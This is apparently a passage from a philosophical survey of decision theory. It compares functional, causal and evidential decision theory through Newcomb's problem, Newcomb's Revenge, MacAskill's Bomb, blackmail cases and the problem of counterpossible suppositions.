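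Greene proposes to test decision theories with thought experiments modelled on drug trials, which vary the treatment and hold fixed whatever doesn't depend on it. If the experiment varies the *act*, it holds the forecast fixed, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If it varies the *decision theory* that agents follow, a reliable predictor's forecasts change too, so followers of a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000 and the rest $1,000. Because both experiments measure causal effects, Greene thinks a causalist can accept one-boxing without adopting the evidential account of expected utility.

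His experiments also control for several things that could distort the results. The agents' probabilities match the real chances, and they have unlimited ability to calculate, because followers' false beliefs or slow arithmetic are not faults in the theory. The rewards can depend on what an agent does or would do, but not on which theory she follows. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective.

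On this approach, McClennen's, Gauthier's and Meacham's theories share a justification, which is that people who follow them get better results. Greene can also use the approach to criticize them. McClennen's resolute chooser does badly without advance warning, and Gauthier's later theory does badly in problems involving threats. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive theory tells people to give up smoking even when a hidden condition causes the cancer, which deprives them of a pleasure without saving anyone.

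The causal version avoids that mistake, but Greene doubts that it reliably one-boxes. It has the agent choose a strategy as though she had no evidence, so she wouldn't know whether the forecast had already happened. With a perfect predictor, she should choose one-boxing only if she thinks there is more than a 0.001 probability that the forecast is still to come. Greene sees no good way to determine that probability. He suggests that FDT might solve the problem because it doesn't depend on time.

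The result of Greene's own experiment depends on when the prediction is made. If the predictor made it before the agent was born, her decision theory can't influence it, and the experiment doesn't support one-boxing. Greene says such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than her rationality. FDT recommends one-boxing in that case too, so it needs a different defense there.

Greene argues that the experiment should vary theories and not acts because, once we set aside differences in goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, it would be odd if rationality held people back. Parfit accepts that rationality can hold people back when he says that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A two-boxer can accept the results of both experiments and say that the one varying theories shows which theory it is useful to follow, while the one varying acts shows which act is rational.

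### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz challenges the assumption that one-boxers do better overall. In his *Newcomb's Revenge*, you can again take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. But this time a demon has predicted what you would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem. She has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take both boxes there, and nothing if she predicted that you would take only one.

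Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, including people who follow FDT, because the demon wasn't predicting this choice. With perfect predictors, the payoffs are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Committed one-boxer in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Committed two-boxer in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose that a fraction f of the problems people face are Newcomb's problem and the rest are Revenge. The average payoffs are then:

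One-boxer: 1,000,000f + 1,000(1 − f)

Two-boxer: 1,000f + 1,001,000(1 − f)

One-boxers and two-boxers do equally well when 1,999,000f = 1,000,000, where f is the share of cases that are Newcomb's problem rather than Revenge, so f is about 0.50025. Being a one-boxer therefore pays only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more common than Revenge. Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched, and that we can't say which disposition is better without more information about the world.

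The commenter who sees Newcomb's problem throughout everyday trust replies that vengeful demons are rare by comparison. This seems right about ordinary life, though Revenge has everyday counterparts too. A gang, for example, might recruit only people who would cheat a friend for $1,000. Situations that reward trustworthiness are probably more common, but then one-boxing is the more useful disposition because of how people happen to behave.

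MacAskill makes a similar point in his critique of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which decision theory you would want your child to have, and MacAskill answers that it depends on the world she lives in. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was inside, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

Greene can accept all of this. Revenge meets his conditions for a proper experiment, because the demon responds to what people would do, not to which theory they follow. He already suspects that no theory does best in every proper experiment, so he ranks theories relative to the problem being studied. He can therefore recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and both boxes in Revenge. Revenge is a bigger problem for the broader claim that followers of FDT get more utility than everyone else.

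### Is Revenge unfair?

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a mind reader who gives a million dollars to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and they grant that FDT does badly in that case. They limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior "in the dilemma at hand". They say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all such problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one in which it does worse than a rival.

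Revenge is unfair by this standard because the million depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, whereas Newcomb's problem is supposed to be fair because the million depends on what she will do in Newcomb's problem itself. But a causalist will deny that the contents of the box depend on her present behavior, since the predictor filled it yesterday. If "depends" means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair too. The standard separates the two problems only if a forecast can depend on the choice it predicts, which two-boxers don't accept.

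It is also unclear where one dilemma ends and another begins. If heads and tails are separate dilemmas in the counterfactual mugging, your $10,000 on heads depends on what you would do in another dilemma, so the problem is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the whole arrangement, including the coin toss, is a single dilemma. But then we can toss a coin to decide whether you face Newcomb's problem or Revenge, and call that a single dilemma too. Your payoff then depends only on your behavior in that dilemma, and being a committed one-boxer no longer has any advantage.

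Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of Fiona. The outcome depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. They would rather compare her result with that of a causal decision theorist who must act differently from his own copy, but they don't know how to translate unfair problems this way in general.

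### Three ways to measure success

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. MacAskill makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who sometimes discuss how agents do over time, sometimes averages over repetitions of a single problem, and sometimes what an agent would get in worlds other than her own.

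One way to measure success is to hold fixed the agent's actual situation, including what is already in the boxes, and compare what each act would get her. By this measure, two-boxing is better by $1,000. An agent who doesn't know her situation can't apply the measure directly, but she can maximize the expectation of what she would get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bacon (2022) has shown that only following CDT maximizes this expectation.

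Abram Demski, responding to MacAskill, judges a policy as updateless decision theory does, by its expected utility under the *prior*, the agent's probabilities before she observes anything. MacAskill objects that this could make her ignore what she learns. If she expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and prefers hummus, he thinks she surely should not choose avocado because of her prior. Demski replies that "eat whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy, with a higher expected utility under the prior than "always eat avocado". His measure differs from ordinary updating only when her response to one observation also affects the outcome in situations where she observes something else, as in Transparent Newcomb.

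Demski adds that representing decision problems as one-player games removes the need for a fairness condition, because such games can't represent unfair problems. But it seems possible to represent Revenge this way, by treating the demon's forecast as the move that the agent's policy makes in Newcomb's problem. An updateless agent whose prior makes Revenge more likely than Newcomb's problem will then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem itself. Revenge is therefore not a counterexample to Demski's measure, but it means that the measure favors one-boxing only with a suitable prior.

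Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would produce the highest average utility. He proposes *personal decision theory*, which tells each agent to do what she believes would be best for her. He defines EDT and CDT in terms of averages over the population. If smoking benefits 60% of people and harms 40%, followers of CDT who know only this will all smoke, leaving 40% of them worse off, while followers of personal decision theory will each do what suits them.

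Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is best by this measure if the agents' beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Having correct beliefs is very demanding, because followers of personal decision theory must know exactly what each act would bring them, while followers of CDT need to know only the averages. Some of personal decision theory's advantage comes from this extra information.

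The proof doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem when a theory can influence the forecast as well as the act. In this problem, personal decision theory and CDT recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing a two-boxing theory instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Two-boxers gain $1,000 from the transparent box but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average from the opaque one, so they do better only if Δ is less than 0.001. If the predictor examines people after the policy-maker has trained them, Δ will probably be much larger, and EDT does better. If the predictor made the forecasts before the training, Δ is zero and the two-boxing theories do better.

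| Measure of success | Result in Newcomb's problem | Theory it favors |
|---|---|---|
| What each act would get the agent in her actual situation | Two-boxing wins by $1,000 | CDT |
| Expected utility of each policy under the prior | One-boxing wins, unless the prior gives too much weight to problems like Revenge | Updateless decision theory |
| Average utility if everyone had to follow the theory | Depends on whether the theory influences the forecast | Personal decision theory when Sjölander's assumptions hold; EDT in Newcomb's problem if Δ is above 0.001 |

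Demski argues that the choice between measures isn't arbitrary. He says CDT and EDT would often, by their own standards, recommend adopting FDT for later problems, whereas FDT would recommend itself. But a follower of CDT does better, by CDT's standard, to write a successor that still takes both boxes from predictors who have already made their forecasts.

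## Choosing an option known to be worse

The measures of success that favor one-boxing count outcomes other than the one the agent actually gets. In Transparent Newcomb, she can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. When both are full, she would be $1,000 richer if she took both, but functional decision theory (FDT) and most plan-based theories recommend leaving the $1,000 behind. Critics object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't recommend a loss that the agent can see and easily avoid.

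In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz supposes that the second box is empty and asks what would happen if the agent took only that box. It is an ordinary box, and nothing she does can affect its contents. The natural answer is that she would get an empty box, but Yudkowsky and Soares seem committed to saying that she would find a million dollars. Schwarz allows that if the predictor is very reliable, we can also interpret the question in a "backtracking" way, letting the past vary to fit the choice. He advises defenders of FDT to stop making claims about what would happen if she took the box, and to ask only what would be the case if FDT recommended taking it.

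Soares is willing to leave behind the $1,000 he can see. In *Decisions Are for Making Bad Outcomes Inconsistent*, a conversation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017, he says he wants to be the kind of agent who sees two full boxes, and that he can simply decide to take one. He regards the $1,000 as the cost of being that agent, and it is only a thousandth of what he takes home. William MacAskill devised a case in which such an agent loses much more.

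### Bomb

In MacAskill's *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and nothing there if she predicted Left. Her predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left.

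You are also the last person in the universe, and you have a happy life. You know that you will never meet another agent or face another choice that someone has predicted, so you can't be choosing for the sake of your reputation or future dealings.

As a commenter on MacAskill's post points out, the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left for free, whatever it would have done on seeing a bomb. Your policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb would then not lead the predictor to plant one, and FDT would agree that you should take Right. The case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor forecast what you would do *on seeing the bomb*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rewrites the story this way. In this version, which the rest of this section uses, the policy "take Left unless there is a bomb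 in it" leads the predictor to put one there.

Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as death. Before the prediction, the two policies have these expected costs:

Take Left on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Take Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Of 10²⁴ people who would take Left, about one would die and the rest would find an empty box and pay nothing, whereas nearly all of 10²⁴ people who would take Right would pay $100. The policy of taking Left is therefore better unless you value your survival at more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. If you valued your life at $1 billion, the expected cost of that policy would be far less than a cent.

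| | Before the prediction | On seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | One chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death | Certain death |
| Take Right | Almost certain loss of $100 | Certain loss of $100 |

Both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommend taking Right. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulated it in 2017, recommends Left. MacAskill considers this much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

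Some of the horror may come from the stakes. Another commenter suspects that most people would refuse $100 to press a button with one chance in 10²⁴ of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. With an error rate of 1%, the policy of taking Left would cost $10 on average, and taking Right would cost $99. An agent who sees the fine in Left would then choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Choosing to lose $1,000 still seems strange, but no stranger than leaving $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb.

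The recommendation also depends on extreme trust in the predictor. If you had initially allowed a one-in-a-million chance that she plants bombs whatever she predicts, the policy of taking Left would carry about a one-in-a-million risk of death. It would then be better than taking Right only if you valued your life at less than $100 million. With such ordinary doubts, an updateless agent could easily take Right. MacAskill can stipulate these doubts away, but someone who imagines the scene may find them hard to set aside.

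### What Guaranteed Payoffs forbids

MacAskill draws a general principle from the case and calls it *Guaranteed Payoffs*. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of the utility of each act should choose the act with the most utility. He thinks that nobody needs a theory of expected utility to make such a choice. One objection is that a careful reasoner is never certain about the world. MacAskill replies that she should be certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover cases of near certainty.

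The principle forbids taking Left, and it also forbids leaving the $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb, paying the driver once you are home from the desert, and paying in the counterfactual mugging. It allows one-boxing when the box is opaque, because you don't know what the box contains.

The principle assumes that an agent should disregard outcomes she knows didn't happen, which CDT and EDT accept and updateless theories reject. Some of MacAskill's commenters think it simply assumes CDT, but that can't be quite right, since an evidential decision theorist also obeys it. Demski says that if MacAskill had specified only that Left is very bad and Right is slightly bad, CDT and EDT would treat this as the same decision problem as Bomb. For FDT it would be a completely different problem, because the description would leave out how the bomb got there.

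Parfit's hitchhiker is awkward for anyone who finds the principle obvious. Many people who would take Right in Bomb think it reasonable to pay the driver, although not paying is just as certain to leave them better off. MacAskill can explain this with what he calls *Global CDT*, which uses causal expected utility to assess characters and rules as well as acts. On this view, the right act is not to pay, but it may be right to be the kind of person who pays. People who approve of paying might therefore be judging the hitchhiker's character, though defenders of FDT will say they are judging the act.

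### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz gives a less exotic case with the same structure as Bomb. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money and he refuses, his secret comes out and she is exposed as a blackmailer, which is bad for both of them. He would rather pay, and she knows this, so blackmailing him is in her interest. If she knew that he would refuse no matter what, she would leave him alone. The $1 demand discussed earlier comes from Schwarz's harsher version of this story. FDT recommends refusing in both versions.

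One of his commenters objects that FDT doesn't always recommend this, because a fallible blackmailer will sometimes approach people who refuse. The commenter compares demands of $1 and $99,000 from someone who could do $100,000 of damage. Suppose that the blackmailer misjudges people with probability e, whether or not they would pay. The expected costs of the two policies are:

Pay a demand of d: (1 − e) × d

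Refuse: e × $100,000

If the demand is $99,000, refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer's error rate e is below about one half. If the demand is $1, refusing is better only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in 100,000. So an agent who follows FDT would pay $1 to a blackmailer with 99.9% accuracy.

Schwarz replies that the blackmailer in his story can be accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing. That is enough for a counterexample, but the calculation also shows that FDT gives the advice he calls insane only when the predictor is far more accurate than any human blackmailer.

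### Which theories accept the loss

Guaranteed Payoffs forbids both giving up the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb and taking the bomb. But an agent who sees two full boxes has already benefited from being a one-boxer, while an agent who sees the bomb has gained nothing from being someone who would take Left, because the predictor predicted her choice incorrectly.

Gauthier's 1994 theory treats the two cases differently, as it does assurances and failed threats. Suppose the agent committed herself early enough to influence the prediction. If she sees two full boxes, keeping her commitment leaves her better off than if she had never made it, so she takes one. If she sees a bomb, keeping her commitment would leave her dead instead of $100 poorer, so she takes Right. A predictor would foresee this, so she will nearly always find a bomb and pay $100, which seems a small price for a theory that never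 requires her to burn.

McClennen's resolute chooser has no such way out. If she resolved to carry out a threat and the threat fails to deter, she carries it out even if this only does harm. A commenter on MacAskill's post defends such resolve with the example of nuclear deterrence. A state that always does what is best at the time would not retaliate after an attack, so its threat to retaliate won't deter anyone who understands this. This gives a state a reason to want such resolve, but Gauthier came to think that the reason doesn't make retaliation rational.

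Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some are about when it is rational not to reconsider a plan, and others are about whether the agent's way of deliberating is rational, instead of whether her act is. The first kind seems unlikely to help in Bomb, because the agent sees that her plan will kill her and so has a very strong reason to reconsider it. The second kind raises the question that Gauthier and his critics dispute, which is whether a good way of deliberating makes each resulting act rational.

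A resolute chooser who evaluates plans causally may not be committed to taking Left in Bomb. The predictor is long dead, so nothing she resolves now can influence the prediction, and she has no reason to resolve to take Left. The causal version of Meacham's cohesive theory gives the same answer if the prediction came before her birth. The evidential version and updateless decision theory recommend Left, because they rank policies by probabilities that aren't updated on her seeing the bomb.

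FDT's advice depends on how the agent uses her observation of the bomb. If she uses it only to select which output to intervene on, as in the 2017 equation, she takes Left. If she intervenes and then holds the bomb's presence fixed, she takes Right, but the same method has her take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb.

The intermediate method, which updates on the bomb and then lets it vary with her output, recommends whichever option she was certain she would not take. If she was certain that she would take Right, the bomb shows that the predictor was right about her. If her procedure had returned Left, the same accurate predictor would have put no bomb there, so Left looks $100 better. If she was certain that she would take Left, the bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake. If that mistake is held fixed, taking Left kills her, so she should take Right.

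| Theory | Two full boxes | Bomb in view | $1 blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Take both | Right | Pay |
| Resolute choice, if she resolved to give up the sure gain | Take one | Left | Refuse |
| Gauthier's 1994 theory, if she made the same commitment | Take one | Right | Pay |
| Evidential cohesive theory and updateless decision theory | Take one | Left | Refuse |
| FDT, using the observation only to select the output | Take one | Left | Refuse |
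| FDT, updating and then intervening | Take one, if she had been certain she would | The opposite of what she had been certain of | The opposite of what she had been certain of |
| FDT, holding the observation fixed | Take both | Right | Pay |

The table assumes that the predictor is accurate enough that refusing is the better policy. The 2020 paper by Levinstein and Soares leaves open whether the agent updates before intervening, so Bomb is a clear counterexample to the 2017 version of the theory but not to the 2020 version. Anyone who defends the 2020 version on this basis has to accept that its advice changes with what the agent expected to do.

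### When even the policy doesn't pay

A defender of FDT can say that refusing blackmail and taking Left are good policies with rare bad results, but can't say the same about *Procreation*, another of Schwarz's cases. An agent is deciding whether to have a child, and she knows that having one would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against procreating, there is a significant probability that she wouldn't exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT, she should procreate.

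Suppose, with invented numbers, that a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life with a child 20, and not existing 0. Let p be the probability that her father's choice depended on what FDT recommends. Then FDT gives:

U(procreate) = 20

U(don't procreate) = (1 − p) × 100

Under FDT, she should procreate if p is greater than 80%. Under CDT, she should not, because she already exists and can have the life worth 100.

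In Newcomb's problem, an agent who became a one-boxer early enough would be richer. In Procreation, the agent's father used the same theory as she does, but he didn't predict her choice, and nothing about her ever influenced him. If she had been a causal decision theorist all her life, she would still have been born, and she would be happier.

One commenter argues that the story is impossible. If the agent's father was in exactly her situation, then so was his father, and so on back to an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anyone's use of FDT. That ancestor would have had no reason to procreate, so the later generations would never have been born. Schwarz answers that his agent only has *reason to believe* that her father faced the same choice. She could be wrong, or her father could have had similar evidence about his own father, so the regress doesn't make her beliefs incoherent.

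Another commenter calls the comparison unfair because the two women face different problems. On this view, a causal decision theorist who decides not to procreate gets a good life, whereas a follower of FDT who made the same decision would not exist. But a causal decision theorist will reply that both women are alive and would both enjoy a childless life. Their payoffs differ only if we already assume that the father's past choice varies with his daughter's present one.

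Schwarz and a commenter work out a smaller case of this kind. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She can't take it, or harm him if he refuses. She convinces him that before paying him, she had read about FDT and worked out that it would recommend returning the $9, that this amused her so much that she paid him in full, and that she would otherwise have paid only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and returns the $9.

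Alice didn't need to know anything about Fred. She would have paid a causal decision theorist $20 too, and he would have kept all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair, since the causal decision theorist's pay depends on what FDT recommends, not on what he does. But a follower of FDT who accepts Alice's story loses $9 every time, so his loss isn't just bad luck under a policy that usually pays.

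### Judging the policy or judging the act

In Bomb, the loss is an unlucky exception, and Demski's reply centers on this. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than an agent who would take Right. He says that complaining about the bomb is like complaining after losing a bet at excellent odds. Another commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares MacAskill to someone who calls the victims of a plane crash fools for having boarded the plane.

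Both comparisons leave out the choice that makes Bomb difficult. The passengers decided to board before they knew that the plane would crash. If one of them learned at the gate that this plane was certain to crash, nobody would tell her to board on the grounds that flying is usually safe. The agent in Bomb likewise knows about the bomb before she chooses. The merit of her policy explains why people who would take Left rarely find a bomb, but it doesn't by itself give her a reason to take Left once she has found one.

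Demski would answer that the description of the problem already includes the other possibilities. He thinks that a decision problem should specify a process that would put agents into it, and that we should judge an agent by how well she does across the whole process. Her certainty that the predictor has erred makes no difference on this standard, because the calculation never used that information. But this reply is convincing only to someone who already accepts that she should choose by probabilities that leave out what she knows.

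The editor also gives a more direct argument against Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you win, you can demand $2, and if you lose, you can pay $1 or back out. The predictor pays the $2 only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing.

Pay when you lose: ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

Back out when you lose: ½ × $0 − ½ × $0 = $0

After losing, you are certain that paying will cost you $1 and gain you nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it. If you obey the principle, you can therefore never profit from such bets, in which you give up a little in one possible outcome to gain more in another.

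Soares describes a case where following CDT loses more money. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code and can release a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release it only if the code makes him confident that the AI would pay. The AI could rewrite itself before he decides, but CDT gives it no reason to make itself refuse, because rewriting can't change the copy he is reading. The AI therefore pays. Soares admits that this won't convince a consistent causal decision theorist, but hopes it will persuade those who haven't yet chosen a theory.

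These examples show that obeying Guaranteed Payoffs can leave an agent worse off. The coin bet is profitable only for someone who would pay even when certain that she has lost. But a causal decision theorist already agrees that she would be better off as such a person. Accepting a certain loss also looks much less attractive in Bomb, where the agent gives up her life so that a version of her who doesn't exist can save $100.

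### Might she be the simulation?

A different reply denies that the agent is certain the bomb in front of her is real. If the predictor simulated her seeing a bomb, the simulation saw what she sees now and reasoned as she does. She may be the simulation, in which case choosing Left will keep the bomb out of the real box. One commenter on MacAskill's post thinks she should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation.

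The probability that she is the simulation depends on what she expects to do. Assume the simulation is conscious and she cares about the real agent's fate as much as her own. If she expects to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb but the real agent almost never does, so she is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. If she expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left then carries a 50% chance of burning to death, and she should take Right if she values her life at more than $200. This reasoning therefore supports whichever choice she already expected to make, and won't persuade someone who was planning to take Right.

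It also requires her to care about someone else. Another commenter imagines an agent who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she makes it. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she should take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole courses of events without marking which person in them is "me". Someone else points out that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter who imagined the selfish agent agrees, but sees no obvious answer to an agent who says that she made no such commitment and is now better off taking Right.

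The reply fails completely if the agent knows that she is real. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so an agent who is conscious knows that she isn't it. A reader of the post objects that if the agent can tell the difference, it may influence her choice, and the simulation will then be a poor guide to what she does. That is a fair warning about simulations, but a predictor might not need one. It could forecast her choice from a much simpler model that nobody could mistake for a person. (Neal's exception for predictors that simulate a participant's thoughts also depends on this distinction.)

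In his comments, Schwarz answers a LessWrong user who extends the idea to blackmail. The user argues that the person facing the demand might be only a hypothetical version of you, and that your decision determines whether that is the case. If you refuse, on this view, the blackmail probably never happened. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

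### Making the situation impossible

The title of Soares's conversation refers to his view that the purpose of a decision procedure is to make it contradictory for the agent to end up with a bad outcome. His simplest example has no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The problem also states that she knows she will take the $100 only if the ray hits.

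An evidential decision theorist reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes $1, and the statement about her is true. A causal decision theorist and an agent who follows FDT both take the $100, so the statement is false of them. Because of how they choose, neither can be put in the problem as described.

Soares argues that an agent can do the same to a blackmailer. A blackmailer who predicts accurately has to consider what she would do in situations that may never arise, such as receiving a demand. If she would refuse, the blackmailer doesn't send the demand, and the situation remains hypothetical. Soares's slogan is that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

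If the predictor in Bomb were infallible, an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb could never see one. Anyone who did see a bomb would take Right, even if she firmly believed she wouldn't. The advice to take Left would therefore never kill anyone, which would make it hard to use the case as a counterexample to that advice.

But MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes, so an agent can see the bomb, take Left and die without contradicting anything in his story. A commenter on Schwarz's review makes the same mistake in arguing that nearly all the cases in which FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible. Schwarz answers that he meant all his predictors to be fallible. Soares's defenders could weaken the claim to say that decisions make bad outcomes *unlikely*, but this only repeats that an agent with the right policy rarely meets the bomb. If she is certain that the predictor has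 erred about her, no choice she makes can render her situation logically impossible.

### The argument in 2026

Seven years after MacAskill's post, *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (29 June 2026) renewed the dispute. It repeats Bomb and adds a case in which the agent has already received the benefit. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy forecasts whether you would painfully cut off your leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit at the time. It wakes you only if it predicts that you would. You are now awake, and the thirty years have passed. FDT recommends cutting off your leg. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* calls this crazy, since the probability that you are awake is already 100%.

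The case is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg in place of the $1,000. It makes the objection harder to dismiss as a complaint about bad luck, because 999 of every thousand people who would cut off a leg wake up and have to do it. Gauthier's condition doesn't release them from the commitment, since someone who keeps it is better off than if she had stayed asleep. A defender has to say that thirty years of life were worth a leg and that she must now cut it off. People who would pay the driver may accept this reasoning for money but not for a leg, and it isn't obvious what principle would justify the difference.

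A reply published within a week of the post recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. A criminal locks a company's files only if he predicts that it will pay $100 to recover them, because attacking a company that refuses would cost him money. A company that never pays will almost never be attacked. If the criminal wrongly predicts that it will pay, it loses its files, just as the agent in Bomb loses her life. According to the reply, a predictor of this kind turns the decision into a game against another player, and strategies in games often involve accepting a loss in one situation for gains in others. The comparison makes refusal look more familiar, but real companies expect further attacks and have reputations. MacAskill removed both factors by making the agent the last person alive.

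*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on 8 July, applies the interpretation of FDT as a theory of commitment to Bomb. In its version, taking the Right box sets off a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The agent knows it would be sensible to accept the mess, but after weeping and pacing for over an hour she takes Left, because backing out would feel like a betrayal of her earlier self. The post's author prefers a less modest view of FDT, but hopes this one will make the choice at least humanly intelligible. Accepting this interpretation also means conceding MacAskill's point, because if taking Left is an act of loyalty and not a rational choice, it is no exception to Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle about rational choice.

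## How a prediction depends on a decision procedure

Whenever FDT and CDT disagree, as they do about Bomb, FDT's advice relies on a claim about what would have happened if the agent's decision procedure had given another output. Some critics doubt that such claims make sense, since a mathematical function could not have given another output. Others doubt that there is any fact about which predictions depend on a person's procedure.

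### Supposing something impossible

Suppose Fiona's procedure, given the facts of Newcomb's problem, returns "one box". A causal decision theorist asks what would have happened if she had taken both boxes, which is possible because she could have grabbed the second box by accident. But a functional decision theorist asks what would have happened if the procedure had returned "both boxes" given the same facts, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 adding up to a different number.

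Philosophers usually assess a conditional by checking whether its second part is true in the possible situations most like ours where its first part is true. If the first part is true in no possible situation, the conditional counts as true on the standard account, whatever its second part is.

Schwarz raises a similar worry in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a false statement of arithmetic. If Fiona reasons this way, she must conclude that if her function had returned "both boxes", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill instead considers the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He argues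 that because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, such a world would have no atoms or electrons, and nothing in it would have any value.

Fiona needs a more limited supposition, which changes one output and keeps nearly all of mathematics the same. Schwarz suspects that this would break the axioms of probability. Suppose she remains certain of basic arithmetic. Arithmetic implies that her function returns "one box", and the axioms require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so she must give "one box" a probability of 1. But she is supposing that the function returns "both boxes", so that output must also have a probability of 1. The probabilities of two incompatible outputs can't add up to more than 1.

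Expected utility is an average only if the probabilities used as weights add up to 1. If a full box and an empty box both had a probability of 1, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than anyone can win. Such incoherence also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem of James Joyce's to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler constraints on preference, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

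Schwarz also asks whether Fiona, when she supposes that her function gives a different output in one problem, can hold fixed what it returns in another. If she can't, FDT may tell her to perform an act in this problem because a *different* act would have advantages in some other problem.

### Whichever procedure she has

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek defends FDT against this objection, although he is a causal decision theorist. He sets aside whether FDT's advice is right and argues that the theory needs impossible suppositions less often than its defenders think.

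His first answer relies on an ambiguity in the phrase "Fiona's decision procedure". If Ann lives at number 37, the number of her house could have been even in the sense that her house could have had a different number, though 37 itself couldn't have been even. Likewise, "Fiona's decision procedure" can refer to the particular function Fiona actually has, which couldn't have returned anything else, or to whichever function she has in the situation we are imagining. On the second reading, supposing that her procedure returns "both boxes" just means supposing that she reasons differently, which is possible. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent should suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem.

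Kocurek thinks that on this reading, FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, staying in Damascus, and smoking when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The reading also suits people, who rarely know what function describes their own reasoning. An agent needs the impossible supposition only if she is certain that she has a particular function and would remain certain of this even while supposing that it returned something else. Kocurek calls this condition *Counterfactual Robustness*.

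But the second reading changes FDT's advice in other cases. In Procreation, the agent's reason to have a child is that her father may have used the same theory. She loses this reason on the second reading, because her father reasoned before she did and would have reasoned the same way even if she had reasoned differently. Alice's trick for getting $9 back from Fred also fails, because she paid him according to FDT's advice, and Fred can suppose that he reasons differently without supposing that this advice changes.

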